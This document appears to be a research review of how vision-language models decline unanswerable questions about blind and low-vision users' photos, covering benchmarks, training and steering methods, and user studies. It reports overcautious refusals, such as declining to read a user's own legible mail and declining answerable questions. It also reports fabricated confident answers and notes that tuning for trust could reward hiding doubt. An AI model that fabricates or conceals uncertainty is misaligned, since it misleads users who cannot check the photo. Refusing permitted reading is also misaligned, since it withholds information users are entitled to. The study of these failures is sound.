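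None of the four models fully identified a badly framed box of Kellogg's Corn Pops or a blurred, rotated package of hydrocortisone cream, but sighted people can recognize both. The best response to such a photo may be to pass it to a volunteer, who could answer at once, but a volunteer cannot read a label that is outside the frame. Both kinds of photo occur with medicines. The study cites an earlier analysis of 265 VizWiz photos of medication packages, of which only 46% were legible.

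### Asking without a hint

Many tests of abstention offer "unanswerable" as one of several options or ask outright whether the picture is sufficient. A blind user asking about a pill bottle gives the model no such hint. The researchers He and Chen built a test called VAD-R to see what models do without one.

The researchers began with unedited photos from an existing collection and had a Qwen model write answerable and unanswerable questions about them. After a first quality check, 30,386 questions remained. The researchers then trained a classifier on the question text and removed the questions whose answerability it could predict. This left 8,357 questions, 4,066 of them marked unanswerable. A second model checked those 4,066 against the photos and passed 926. Adding an equal number of answerable questions brought the set to 1,852, and 300 of these form the test. A person audited 100 of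 the test questions and confirmed 93. In about half of the unanswerable questions, the relevant part of the picture is too small or lacks detail, and in 44% something hides it. A question can be unanswerable for more than one reason.

He and Chen then tested eleven models in two ways. In one, they gave the model only the photo and the question. In the other, they asked it to answer yes or no whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the image. The table gives the results for five of the models, in percent.

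| Model | Declined unanswerable questions, no hint | Declined answerable questions, no hint | Said "no" to unanswerable questions | Said "no" to answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5 | 2.6 | 96.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6 | 3.3 | 98.7 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.9 | 0 | 89.4 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 22.0 | 0 | 86.0 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 13.3 | 0 | 68.0 | 18.7 |

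Without a hint, the models tried to answer nearly every question. When asked directly whether a question could be answered, they identified most of the unanswerable ones but also rejected answerable ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected more than half of those. Counting was the hardest skill, and without a hint no model abstained on more than 13% of the unanswerable counting questions.

Developers can put such a hint into an assistant's standing instructions, but its effect is hard to predict. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on 900 unanswerable questions from the MoHoBench test. With an instruction before the question to decline if the image lacked evidence, the smallest model's rate of declining rose from 13.9% to 40.9%, and the other two reached about 65%. Moving the instruction after the question lowered the rate by about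 8 points in two models and raised it by 15 in the third. An instruction that works well with one model may therefore need rewriting when the developer switches to another.

### A signal inside the model

The gap between the two ways of asking led He and Chen to look at what happens inside the model before it answers. At each layer, a model represents the text and picture so far as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers took the hidden state at the last word of the prompt for many questions and averaged it separately over the answerable and the unanswerable ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, *d*, scaled to length one. A new question with hidden state *h* then gets the score

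*z* = (*h* − *c*) · *d* / *σ*,

where *c* is the midpoint between the two averages and *σ* adjusts for how widely the scores spread. A positive score suggests an answerable question.

In Qwen2.5-VL 3B, this score ranked a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one about 90% of the time, even though the researchers had found the direction using the yes-or-no prompt and applied it to plain questions. The model declined to answer only 13% of the unanswerable questions. He and Chen suggest that training rewards models for producing answers, so the information is present in the model but does not change its reply.

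That explanation is plausible but unproven. A separate classifier can find a pattern in a model's hidden states that the model never uses. The pattern may also be partly specific to this test. He and Chen later trained a model to act on its hidden states, and it correctly classified questions as answerable or unanswerable only 54% of the time on TUBench and 55% on UNK-VQA, compared with 87% on their own test.

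### Training models to decline

He and Chen's training method, Rep2Act, has three steps:

1. With the model itself frozen, train a small classifier to predict from the hidden states whether a question is answerable.
2. Train the model to write a single letter before anything else, A for answerable or U for unanswerable, and then to give reasons and a reply that fit the letter.
3. When a user asks a question, average the classifier's probability with the model's own probability for the letter A. If the result is at least one half, the model answers, and otherwise it declines.

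On VAD-R, the 3B model went from declining 13% of the unanswerable questions to 86%. It also went from declining none of the answerable questions to 13%. Its scores on three general vision tests hardly changed. He and Chen also checked whether models gave the right reason for declining. On the same model, an older method that attaches a stock apology to the reply chose correctly between answering and declining 81% of the time. But only 26% of its replies gave a right answer or a valid reason for declining, because it often gave a wrong reason. A user who hears that a label is cut off when it is out of focus will move the camera the wrong way.

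Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, studied a cruder failure, in which a model answers about a blank picture or the wrong picture as if it were the right one. They trace it to the arithmetic of training. A model trained on pairs of pictures and questions tries to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. Let *A* be the answer, *Q* the question and *V* the picture. The best possible model that ignores the picture does worse than the best one that uses it by exactly

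*H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*),

which is the uncertainty about the answer given only the question, minus the uncertainty that remains once the picture is known too. If most questions are like "What color is the banana?", this difference is close to zero and training barely discourages guessing. Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched pictures, so nothing teaches a model what to do with one.

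Their remedy is to show the model each training question four times, with the right picture, a blank one, a wrong picture of the same kind and a picture of a different kind. The model should decline to answer in the last three cases. An earlier stage trains the model to match questions with the right pictures. The researchers did 15 training runs on ten models. Before training, the models gave unsupported answers to between 45% and 88% of the blank and wrong pictures, and afterwards to between 3% and 18%. An automatic judge scored the replies, and a comparison with human labels suggests that it overcounts unsupported answers.

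Over four training runs on Qwen2.5-VL 7B that differed only in their random starting point, the rate of wrongful abstention ranged from 3.5% to 25%, compared with 2.6% for the original model. In one run on InternVL3 8B, unsupported answers fell to 2.9%, but the model declined 44% of the valid questions. Developers can reduce wrongful abstention without retraining by making the model slightly less likely to begin a reply by declining. In one run this cut wrongful abstention from 29% to 10%, with unsupported answers at 10%.

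Whether a model learns to decline depends heavily on its training examples. Training on valid pictures alone raised the rate of unsupported answers from 45% to 96%. When Ahmed and colleagues added only blank pictures, the model learned to decline those but still answered about 92% of questions with mismatched pictures. Teaching it to decline unanswerable questions about valid pictures did little to help it decline when the picture was blank or mismatched. A developer who wants an assistant to decline when a label is half out of frame should probably train it on such photos.

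Training can also produce replies that both decline and attempt an answer. Suresh and colleagues trained their three models with four methods, and the two strongest made the models decline at least 84% of the unanswerable questions with no instruction. In the smallest model, however, around 30% of the replies under one or both prompts were mixed in this way. A blind user listening to such a reply may stop after the first sentence and miss the contradiction, which a sighted reader can spot by skimming.

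### Steering a model without retraining it

Another approach changes the model's hidden states while it runs, without retraining it. Suresh and colleagues took a model's average hidden state on questions it had declined on its own and subtracted its average on questions it had answered. They added a fixed amount of this difference to the model's hidden state as it read the prompt and wrote each word of its reply. This raised the rate at which models declined in all 21 combinations of model and instruction, by 1.1 to 15.1 points. A random change of the same size had no reliable effect.

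The steered models declined none of 704 requests such as "Describe what is visible in the image." This is a weak test of wrongful abstention because almost any photo can be described to some extent. The study did not measure how often the steered models declined specific, answerable questions, such as what flavor is printed on a can. Also, a third of the MoHoBench questions are subjective or philosophical, very different from what people asked VizWiz.

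Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, did measure the downside. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that were more active when the model correctly chose "unanswerable" than when it correctly answered, and for features with the opposite pattern. While the model read a prompt, they strengthened the top three of the first kind and weakened the top three of the second. The change was larger when the abstention features were already active.

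Steering raised LLaVA-1.6 7B's accuracy on unanswerable questions in the UNK-VQA test from 33.2% to 50.3%, but lowered its accuracy on answerable ones from 37.5% to 31.5%. Instructing the model to abstain gave 93.8% on unanswerable questions and 6.1% on answerable ones, making it almost useless for those. A simpler method asked the model whether its own answer was true and discarded answers that got a low probability. Its results were close to steering's, at 48.5% and 30.4%. The test lists "unanswerable" among the choices, so it does not show whether steering would make a model abstain when that option is not offered.

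### From balanced tests back to blind people's photos

Half of the questions in the VAD-R test are unanswerable, compared with about 28% in VizWiz. If the Rep2Act 3B model kept its VAD-R rates on 100 questions with VizWiz's mix, 28 unanswerable and 72 answerable, it would correctly decline about 24 questions and wrongly decline about 10. Its abstention precision would be 71%, compared with 87% on VAD-R. The model without Rep2Act training would attempt all 72 answerable questions but also about 24 of the unanswerable ones.

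Whether the training helps then depends on the stakes. For the user who catches half of errors and can easily ask someone else, the invented losses for an allergen mean that withholding a fabricated answer reduces the user's loss by 9.75 on average, while withholding a correct answer adds 1.5. The model withholds about 20 more fabricated answers than before, which reduces the loss by nearly 200, and the correct answers it withholds add back at most about 14. For the color of a wall, withholding a fabricated answer reduces the loss by only 0.25, or about 5 for all 20, so the user is worse off if the model would have answered the 10 wrongly declined questions correctly.

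The rates would probably be different for blind people's photos. When Ahmed and colleagues blurred valid pictures step by step, one trained model's abstention rate rose from 29% to 63%. Some of those abstentions may have been right, since a badly blurred picture no longer contains the answer, but others may have been for pictures that a person could still read. Chen and He did use VizWiz, but only as training material, and they took only photos that at least seven of the ten workers had called unanswerable. That rule excluded photos like the one of the medicine box, where the vote was six to four.

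None of these 2026 studies reports how often a model abstains correctly on VizWiz's own questions. Karamolegkou and colleagues ran nine open models on the answering test, with scores from 40% to 76%, but they did not separate the unanswerable questions, and the two best models had VizWiz data in their training. The 2026 studies also did not test the developers' largest commercial models on abstention. Size seems to help somewhat. Qwen2.5-VL gave unsupported answers for 45% of blank and wrong pictures at 7 billion parameters and 28% at 72 billion. A newer version helped less. Qwen3.8 27B declined 22% of the unanswerable VAD-R questions without a hint, compared with 18.5% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a much smaller and older model.

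## How blind and sighted people rated the same long answers

In *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024) measured abstention on blind people's own photos. They collected long answers to 600 VizWiz questions from expert describers and six models, a dataset called VizWiz-LF, and counted how often each declined the 230 questions that VizWiz marks as unanswerable. Twenty blind or low-vision people and 20 sighted people rated some of the answers. All six models date from 2023, so their scores are out of date, but the ratings are still the most direct evidence of how a wrong answer comes across to someone who can see the photo and to someone who can't.

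### What the sentences in a long answer do

The researchers drew 150 questions of each of four kinds: naming an object, describing something, reading text, and a mixed group that often needed reasoning or outside knowledge. They kept the blurred and dark photos. VizWiz's crowd workers had taken about 36 seconds per question, and their answers averaged fewer than two words. For the new answers, 20 people experienced in describing images for blind and low-vision people spent almost four minutes on each question and wrote 41 words on average. Answers from OpenAI's GPT-4V averaged 73 words, and those from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro averaged 16.

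Huh and colleagues sorted the sentences into eight roles. Five of them labeled 180 answers by hand. GPT-4 labeled the rest, and its labels were almost as consistent as the researchers' labels were with one another.

| Role | What such a sentence might tell the user |
|---|---|
| Confirmation | The photo shows a carton of soy milk |
| Answer | It expires in September 2015 |
| Answer failure | The expiration date is not visible |
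| Auxiliary information | The carton holds 8 fluid ounces |
| Auxiliary failure | The nutrition panel, which nobody asked about, is too blurred to read |
| Explanation | The picture of soybeans suggests soy milk |
| Suggestion | A clearer photo would help |
| Miscellaneous | Closing remarks and the like |

A hedged answer contains both an answer and an answer failure. For example, an expert asked what was in a bottle wrote that they couldn't tell, then guessed cooking oil because of the amber color and the vegetables on the label, and added that it might be apple juice. GPT-4V often hedged on unanswerable questions. It offered an answer in 64% of its replies to them, and the paper gives both 59% and 82% for how often it admitted failure. So at least 23% of these replies did both, or at least 46% if the higher figure is right.

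The other models were less cautious. One user sent a dark, blurred photo and asked, "What tablet size is it?" The expert and GPT-4V replied that the photo was too poor to tell the size. According to Huh and colleagues, Gemini suggested a size 00 capsule, LLaVA called the tablet small, and Qwen-VL-Chat called it large. BLIP-2 described a 7-inch tablet computer with 128 GB of storage.

### Forty raters and one set of answers

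Before the main study, eight BLV people compared the crowd workers' short answers with the experts' long ones. They preferred the long answer in 75% of comparisons and also found it more plausible. They favored the short answer when the question was about a single attribute, such as the color of a T-shirt.

The main study used answers from GPT-4V, Gemini and the experts. In video calls lasting an hour and a half, each of the 40 participants ranked three answers to each of 12 questions and then rated 36 answers. Of the 20 BLV participants, 16 were totally blind. The researchers compared four conditions:

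- BLV raters with only the question and the answers
- BLV raters who also got a brief description of the photo, written by a crowd worker
- sighted raters without the photo
- sighted raters with the photo

Everyone rated relevance, helpfulness and fluency on a three-point scale. Sighted people who had the photo also rated whether each answer was correct. The others could not know whether an answer was correct, so they rated how plausible it was.

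All four groups ranked the experts and GPT-4V above Gemini. Sighted raters who saw the photo gave Gemini significantly lower marks for correctness and helpfulness, explaining that its answers contained wrong information. Blind and low-vision raters rated all three sources highly plausible, with an average of 0.84 out of 1. A brief description of the photo did not make them noticeably more suspicious, probably because a sentence about a carton on a table doesn't give the date printed on it.

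The two groups answered different questions, so the gap between 0.84 and the sighted raters' lower marks does not measure over-reliance exactly. A rater can reasonably call a wrong answer plausible. When a user asked for the expiration date on some non-dairy cheese, Gemini replied "06 05 2023", while GPT-4V and the expert said they couldn't read it. VizWiz users took their photos between 2011 and 2015, so Gemini's date was almost certainly fabricated, but a rater with only the question and the reply would have had no reason to doubt it. Huh and colleagues also cite earlier research in which BLV people often filled in details to reconcile a puzzling description instead of suspecting an error.

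The study is small, and the paper doesn't report how many people were in each condition, but the plausibility ratings fit what Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues saw in everyday use, where participants reported high trust in an assistant that often fabricated details. People can be wary of AI in general and still believe a particular answer. The 15 blind and low-vision participants in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* rated AI image descriptions in general at only 4.56 out of 7 for reliability.

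### Why a model could gain trust by hiding doubt

In interviews after the ratings, blind and low-vision participants said they trusted answers that were detailed or expressed little doubt. Extensive detail made the answers from GPT-4V and the experts seem more correct, but these answers often mentioned uncertainty due to a poor photo, which lowered trust. Gemini's answers had little detail but rarely expressed doubt, so participants trusted them too.

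It is reasonable to trust a hedged answer less than a firm one. But this means people will trust an assistant that presents guesses as fact more than one that admits doubt, and listeners who can't see the photo have no evidence to correct this. If a developer tuned GPT-4V only to raise BLV people's plausibility ratings, the easiest change would be to keep the detail and delete the sentences that admit doubt. The answers would be no more accurate, and users would lose their only warning that a detail might be wrong.

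This evidence comes from interviews. Huh and colleagues did not show participants the same answer with and without an expression of doubt, as later experiments on warnings have done. A single session also can't show how trust changes over months. A participant in *Say It My Way* wanted AI to be "brutally honest" because honesty would keep its reputation good. That incentive would work if users found out about errors, but blind and low-vision users often don't.

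Blind people are not the only ones drawn to detail. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked general users to compare AI answers of different quality. Many preferred the objectively worse answer when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on.

BLV raters found GPT-4V's remarks about blurry photos repetitive and unnecessary unless they explained why it couldn't answer. A possible reason is that people learn to ignore a warning that comes with most answers. GPT-4V mentioned image quality in 67% of its replies to unanswerable questions and 56% of its replies to answerable ones. Of the 600 questions, 38% were unanswerable, and when GPT-4V mentioned image quality, the chance that a question was unanswerable rose only to 43%. When an expert mentioned it, the chance was 56%, because experts did so in 50% of replies to unanswerable questions and 24% of replies to answerable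 ones.

### Who can stand in for a blind rater

Recruiting blind and low-vision (BLV) raters takes time, but Huh and colleagues concluded that sighted people who rate answers without seeing the photo are a poor substitute. The BLV raters found wrong answers more plausible and extra details less relevant than sighted raters did. They preferred Gemini's short answers for relevance, and complained when GPT-4V described a shirt's surroundings after someone had asked only for its color. A developer relying on sighted raters would therefore underestimate how believable the errors are and how much the extra detail bothers BLV users.

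Sighted people who are shown the photo can check whether an answer is correct, which most BLV raters can't, but they can't judge what it is like to depend on the answer. A sound evaluation needs both groups, with each asked about what it can judge. Older work on navigation also supports this. In *Generating Contextually-Relevant Navigation Instructions for Blind and Low Vision People* (2024), BLV participants rated the instructions as less useful than sighted participants did, and one found those written by a language model wordy or condescending.

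No published study appears to have repeated the four-group comparison with newer models, but several have divided the work between BLV and sighted raters. In *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, Kim, An and colleagues (2025) first had six BLV people rate descriptions of street scenes for qualities such as how afraid they would feel and whether they could act on the information. For the next stage they used 25 sighted annotators and replaced those two qualities with ones that can be checked against the picture, such as whether directions and distances were right and whether the description included anything that wasn't there. That change follows from the VizWiz-LF result. But the sighted annotators also judged whether a description was sufficient, concise and good overall, which are the judgments on which sighted people are least likely to represent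 BLV users' views.

Venugopalan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)*, studied audio description, the narration that fits into pauses in a video's soundtrack. Sighted raters checked the narration against the video, and seven blind or low-vision participants judged the experience of listening. The participants narrowly preferred descriptions written by people, but found those from recent models very helpful for following the video. For the human versions, a sighted professional drafted each script, and a blind colleague listened to the finished track to check that it made sense without the picture.

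Other studies still ask BLV people to rate accuracy. In *VideoA11y* (2025), 40 BLV people rated video descriptions for accuracy on a 10-point scale, and they preferred the AI's descriptions to those of novice human describers more than 80% of the time. Only six were completely blind, and the others may have seen part of the picture. Even so, their accuracy ratings probably measure something close to plausibility, so they are weak evidence that the descriptions were right, though good evidence that people liked them.

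Automatic scores cost less than human ratings, but the simplest can contradict people's judgments. One common score, ROUGE, measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer, and it penalizes long answers for each extra word. When Huh and colleagues used the crowd workers' short answers as references, Gemini scored 0.19, the experts 0.06 and GPT-4V 0.04, although every group of people had ranked Gemini last. *Reference-Based Metrics Are Biased Against Blind and Low-Vision Users’ Image Description Preferences* (Kapur and Kreiss, 2024) found the same kind of bias in the most popular scores for image descriptions. Having GPT-4 compare each answer with the reference put the three sources in a more sensible order, but its scores correlated with human judgments of correctness at no more than 0.46, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

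Newer models are not yet dependable judges either. In *VIABLE*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 plant 12 kinds of error in correct answers to questions about videos, such as clips of someone walking outdoors. Given two guesses, the best judge, GPT-5.4, named the kind of error in only 52.6% of answers with one planted error. It was especially bad at noticing when an answer left out evidence, contradicted itself, or should have asked the user for clarification. Three smaller open models also preferred an answer padded with redundant text to the shorter version, one of them in 80% of pairs. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely did this, but GPT-5.4 chose its own answer over the correct one 94% of the time. Developers also use such judges to provide training rewards, which could teach an assistant to pad its answers even if no user asked for it.

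### Abstention on 600 real questions

Huh and colleagues counted a reply as an abstention if it contained at least one answer-failure sentence. They tested each model twice, once with only the question and photo and once with an added instruction. In that instruction, they told the model it was helping BLV people, listed what makes a question unanswerable (such as blur, darkness, obstruction, bad framing, or text that isn't in the picture), and told it to abstain in those cases. The table gives approximate counts calculated from their percentages.

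| | Unanswerable questions declined, of 230 | Answerable questions declined, of 370 | Unanswerable declined, with instruction | Answerable declined, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 131 | 61 | – | – |
| GPT-4V | 188 | 96 | 202 | 135 |
| Gemini | 32 | 9 | 117 | 63 |
| LLaVA | 32 | 8 | 170 | 73 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 97 | 41 | 193 | 109 |
| BLIP-2 | 37 | 31 | 168 | 117 |
| InstructBLIP | 23 | 14 | 166 | 147 |

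Without the instruction, Gemini and LLaVA declined about one in seven unanswerable questions. GPT-4V declined 82% of them, but also declined about a quarter of the answerable ones. With the instruction, Gemini made about 85 more correct abstentions and about 54 more wrongful ones. LLaVA had a better ratio, with about 138 more correct abstentions and 65 more wrongful ones. GPT-4V, which was already cautious, made about 14 more correct abstentions and 39 more wrongful ones.

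Whether the instruction helps depends on the user. This comparison uses the invented losses for an allergen from the first section and assumes that every abstention on an unanswerable question prevents a fabricated answer and every wrongful one withholds a correct answer. For the user who catches half of errors and can easily ask someone, GPT-4V's 14 extra correct abstentions reduce the loss by about 137 and the 39 wrongful ones add about 59, so the instruction helps. For the user who has nobody to ask, the reduction falls to about 102 and the added loss rises to 156, so the instruction does harm. The instruction given to Gemini helps both users.

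Two other methods did no better. In one, the model reviewed its own answer, listed the problems and revised it. GPT-4V then abstained less often and caught 70% of the unanswerable questions, down from 82%. In the other, the model answered five times and GPT-4 picked the most consistent reply. When one user asked which side of a control turned the oven off, Gemini answered left twice, right twice, and once said the photo was too blurry to tell. The disagreement shows that the model was guessing, but choosing one reply discards that information.

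GPT-4V's 82% can't be compared with the 12% that He and Chen recorded for the much newer GPT-5.4 mini when it got no hint, because the two tests differ too much. VizWiz has many more spoiled photos, and Huh and colleagues counted hedged guesses as abstentions. GPT-5.4 mini is also a small model, while GPT-4V was OpenAI's best at the time.

The trade-off remained in *VisionTrap* (2025), which told models to abstain only when appropriate. Gemini Flash declined 60% of the unanswerable questions and 15% of the answerable ones. LLaVA declined 96.7% of the unanswerable questions, but only because it called almost every question unanswerable.

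The counts for GPT-4V in the table above are uncertain, because the paper's breakdown of sentence roles implies different ones. The breakdown gives answer-failure rates of 59% on unanswerable questions and 38% on answerable ones, or about 136 correct abstentions and 141 wrongful ones. The total is nearly the same as the table's, but this split makes GPT-4V look much worse. The table is probably more reliable, since its row for the experts matches the counts in the paper's text and the breakdown's does not.

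Some of GPT-4V's wrongful abstentions may also have had nothing to do with a lack of evidence. When a user asked for a car's make, model and license plate, GPT-4V identified a Chevrolet Corvette but declined to read the plate for privacy reasons. The classifier does not distinguish such policy refusals from other failures to answer. A reply also counts as a wrongful abstention if GPT-4V admitted doubt about an answerable question and then guessed correctly, even though the user received the right answer.

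### When crowd workers and experts disagree

All of these scores depend on VizWiz's labels, which the experts often disagreed with. The experts answered 99 of the 230 questions labeled unanswerable and declined to answer 61 of the 370 labeled answerable. They therefore agreed with the labels on 440 of the 600 questions, or 73%. The paper's table of abstention results also gives 73%, but the 52% in its text is inconsistent with these counts.

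For many of the 99 questions, some crowd workers had also given answers. When a user asked for all the spices in a cabinet, several workers wrote "unanswerable", while the expert named five and noted that other jars had no visible label. The workers may have meant that nobody could give the complete list, but a partial one would still have helped someone looking for the oregano.

A question can be labeled unanswerable even when most workers answered it. In a sample record that Huh and colleagues published with the data, a user asks for the name of an item. Six of the ten workers named something, including "chicken pot" twice and "potatoes" twice. Three wrote "unsuitable" and one wrote "unanswerable". Because "unsuitable" was the most common single reply, the question was labeled unanswerable. GPT-4V read the package as "Chicken Hot Pot", a ready meal with sliced potatoes, which fits what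 most of the workers saw. The test scores this answer as a failure to abstain.

There are errors in the other direction too. One user asked for the brand of some shoes. Most of the workers named one, but some said Keds and others Vans, and the question counts as answerable. The expert wrote that the photo was blurred and the label wasn't visible. This counts as a wrongful abstention, although it may well have been the most accurate reply. Huh and colleagues attribute the 61 wrongful abstentions mostly to experts who didn't recognize an object. That fits some of them, but in the case of the shoes, the workers seem more likely to have been guessing.

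By VizWiz's labels, GPT-4V chose correctly between answering and abstaining 77% of the time, and the experts 73%. This does not mean that GPT-4V knew better than trained describers when to decline. The experts had several times as long as the crowd to look at each photo, and a model that copied their decisions exactly would score lower than one that copied the crowd's hastier decisions. With this much disagreement between people, a lead of a few points on VizWiz does not show that one model abstains better than another. The experts' answers are also an imperfect standard, because each question has only one expert answer and nobody has measured how often two experts would disagree.

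Researchers who reuse the questions can avoid the labels by judging each reply against its photo. In *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People* (2025), team members compared pairs of descriptions for 92 test questions. They asked which description answered the user's question. If neither did, they favored the one that explained the problem with the photo and avoided overconfident mistakes. This rule favors the admissions of doubt that lowered blind and low-vision raters' trust in GPT-4V.

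## A two-week diary study of 20 people using an AI visual assistant

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues gave 20 blind or low-vision people an assistant to use on their own photos for two weeks, whereas the raters in Huh and colleagues' experiment judged answers to questions that strangers had asked about a decade earlier. The 20 participants rated the assistant after each use, and the researchers then checked its answers against the photos. Participants mostly trusted the assistant, but about a quarter of its answers to questions that the photo could settle contained something false.

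### The app and the people who used it

Commercial apps don't let researchers see what their users ask, so the team built its own app, VisionPal, modeled on Seeing AI. A user took a photo, heard a description from GPT-4o, and could then ask questions about the photo. With each question, the app sent the model the photo and the whole conversation so far. The team told the model to keep its first description to one sentence, because they wanted to see what people would go on to ask. They also told it to leave out what a blind person would already know and include what would probably be useful. They gave it no instructions about blurred photos, uncertainty or private content, so any pattern in when it declined to answer came from OpenAI's training.

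After each use, participants answered a short survey about how satisfied they were with the information, how much they trusted it, where they were and what they had wanted to know. The researchers later interviewed everyone about their entries.

The participants were 19 to 75 years old. Thirteen identified as blind and seven as having low vision, and all but two lived in the United States. Between October and December 2024 they made 551 entries, about two thirds of them in homes. In 375 of these entries they went on to ask questions, 626 in total. They asked whether pomegranates looked ripe and whether a face mask was on the right way. One man who was moving asked where the box from a particular shop was. While running on a treadmill, a Paralympic athlete used the app to check that her guide dog was still nearby.

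### High ratings and uneven answers

Participants filled in the survey for 446 entries. Trust averaged 3.76 out of 5, where 4 meant "trustworthy", and satisfaction averaged 4.13, where 4 meant "somewhat satisfied". Only 26 of the trust ratings were in the bottom two categories.

The first descriptions deserved these ratings. The researchers gave a description 3 points if it contained nothing false, 2 if it contained one false detail, and 1 if it contained more than one. The average was 2.9, and 92% of descriptions scored 3. The answers to follow-up questions were much worse. The researchers judged 549 of the 626 questions answerable and sorted the replies to those.

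| Reply to an answerable question | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 56.6% |
| Partly correct (incomplete, but nothing false) | 35 | 6.4% |
| Partly incorrect (a mixture of true and false) | 43 | 7.8% |
| Incorrect | 79 | 14.4% |
| Declined | 59 | 10.8% |
| No reply because of a technical failure | 18 | 3.3% |
| Ignored the question | 4 | 0.7% |

In total, 122 replies contained false information. That is 22.2% of the answerable questions and 26% of the 468 that the app actually answered.

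Some of the gap between descriptions and answers comes from the scoring. Descriptions lost points for false details but not for omissions, so the model could keep to the obvious in its single sentence. When answering a question, it had to report what the user wanted to know, which was often the small print. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues interpret the gap as a difference between a "captioning skill", which current models have, and a "visual assistant" skill, which they lack. They also cite research showing that models become less reliable as conversations grow longer, but that can't explain much here because the average conversation contained fewer than two questions.

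The gap matters for calibrated trust because users hear a description every time they take a photo, and the descriptions are nearly always free of errors. One woman said she gradually stopped cross-checking the app's answers because it kept getting things right. If she based her trust mainly on the descriptions, she was judging the app by the easier of its two tasks.

Low ratings usually came from people who quickly found out that the app was wrong. A man boarding a plane gave the lowest satisfaction rating after the app misread his seat number. A woman gave a low trust rating when the app told her the wrong place for a button on a car stereo. The man who asked about mold on his cheese also gave a low rating, but only because a friend saw the mold.

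The researchers counted 122 replies with false information but only 26 low trust ratings. These counts aren't directly comparable, because one conversation can contain several errors and some entries have no rating. The paper breaks the ratings down by the user's goal and location, but not by whether the answers were right. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that participants did not notice many of the errors, or did not mind them.

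### Which questions went wrong

The app's accuracy depended heavily on the kind of question.

| What the user wanted | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text, numbers or graphics read | 156 | 41% correct or partly correct, 35% with errors, 18% declined |
| Something named | 121 | 58% correct |
| A guess confirmed, such as whether a photo shows two men | 104 | 68% correct |
| A feature, such as color or size | 86 | 77% correct |
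| A general description | 61 | not given separately |
| The position of something | 21 | about a third with errors |

Questions about text made up 28% of the answerable questions, but 44% of the replies with errors and 47% of the refusals. The errors were often in numbers, such as oven temperatures, cooking times, portions, street addresses or dosages, where mistakes are hard to notice.

Other errors were easier to catch. When a man asked how a blind person would change the black ink cartridge in his printer, the app gave detailed instructions that mentioned braille markings. The model had probably added the markings because he had mentioned blindness, which made the fabricated answer sound suited to him. But he could feel that there were none, and he challenged the claim. People can also check an object's position by reaching for it, which may be why participants were dissatisfied with 20%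 of the entries in which they were trying to locate something.

The ratings for reading text were also lower than for most goals. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues attribute this to unpredictable refusals and to the app reading some labels in full and summarizing others, which are faults a user can notice. The wrong numbers were not the main cause. A developer who relied on these ratings would make the app refuse less often and read more consistently, but might never learn about the wrong dosages.

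### Refusing legible letters and reading illegible ones

Of the 59 refusals, 28 were replies to questions about text, mostly because the model classed the content as sensitive. The model was inconsistent. One man photographed a letter and received a complete transcription, including details of his salary payments. When another asked for similar details from his mail, the app refused. One woman got several refusals when she asked about gender or eye color, while two other participants got descriptions of their own appearance. A man who meant to ask the app to describe someone wrote "Discord a man there" and got a description, apparently because the misspelled request did not trigger a refusal. The researchers concluded that refusals depended on the content of the request, its wording and the composition of the photo.

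With unreadable text, however, the app still gave confident answers. It therefore abstained in the wrong cases, because a model is more likely to read a legible letter correctly than a blurred label. The refusals depended on the topic of the text, which has little to do with the model's chance of being right.

When VisionPal answered a question about text, it avoided false information 54% of the time (64 of 118 answers). Under the rule from the first section, that would be more than enough for the flavor of a drink. An allergen needs a higher chance of being right. With the invented losses, and a user who catches half of errors, the app should answer only if that chance is at least 64% when the user has nobody to ask, or 87% when they can easily ask someone. If the questions had all been about allergens, the app should have declined many of the readings it gave, unless it could pick out the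 ones that were likely to be right.

For private mail, the threshold moves the other way. Going without an answer does more harm, because the alternative is to let another person read the letter. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues similarly describe the refusals as artificial barriers to information that blind people may struggle to get privately from anyone else. The refusal also didn't keep the letter from OpenAI, because the app had already sent the photo to the model. A model can't identify whose letter or face is in a photo, so some caution may be justified, and companies that sell such apps have to decide how much. But reading out one man's salary while withholding another man's mail doesn't protect people consistently.

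### The 77 questions without a score

All of these percentages cover the 549 answerable questions. The researchers labeled the other 77 (12% of the total) unanswerable because the photo was too blurred, too close or missing what the user had asked about, or because no photo could settle the question, such as what emotion a cat is feeling. They did not score the replies to these 77, so the paper doesn't report how often VisionPal declined to answer them, hedged, or made something up.

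The results leave out the 77 unanswerable questions, on which an assistant most needs to abstain. All 59 refusals in the results were replies to questions that the photo could answer, so by the usual count they are all wrongful abstentions. The study can't show how many justified ones there were. If VisionPal had declined all 77 unanswerable questions, its abstention recall would be 100% and its precision 57%. If it had declined none of them, both would be zero. The 10.8% is therefore a rate of wrongful abstention, not a measure of how cautious the app was. Across all 626 questions, VisionPal may have declined from 9% to 22%.

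Under Wen and colleagues' stricter count, which adds the 122 replies with false information to the 77, recall can't exceed 39%, even if the app handled every unanswerable question perfectly.

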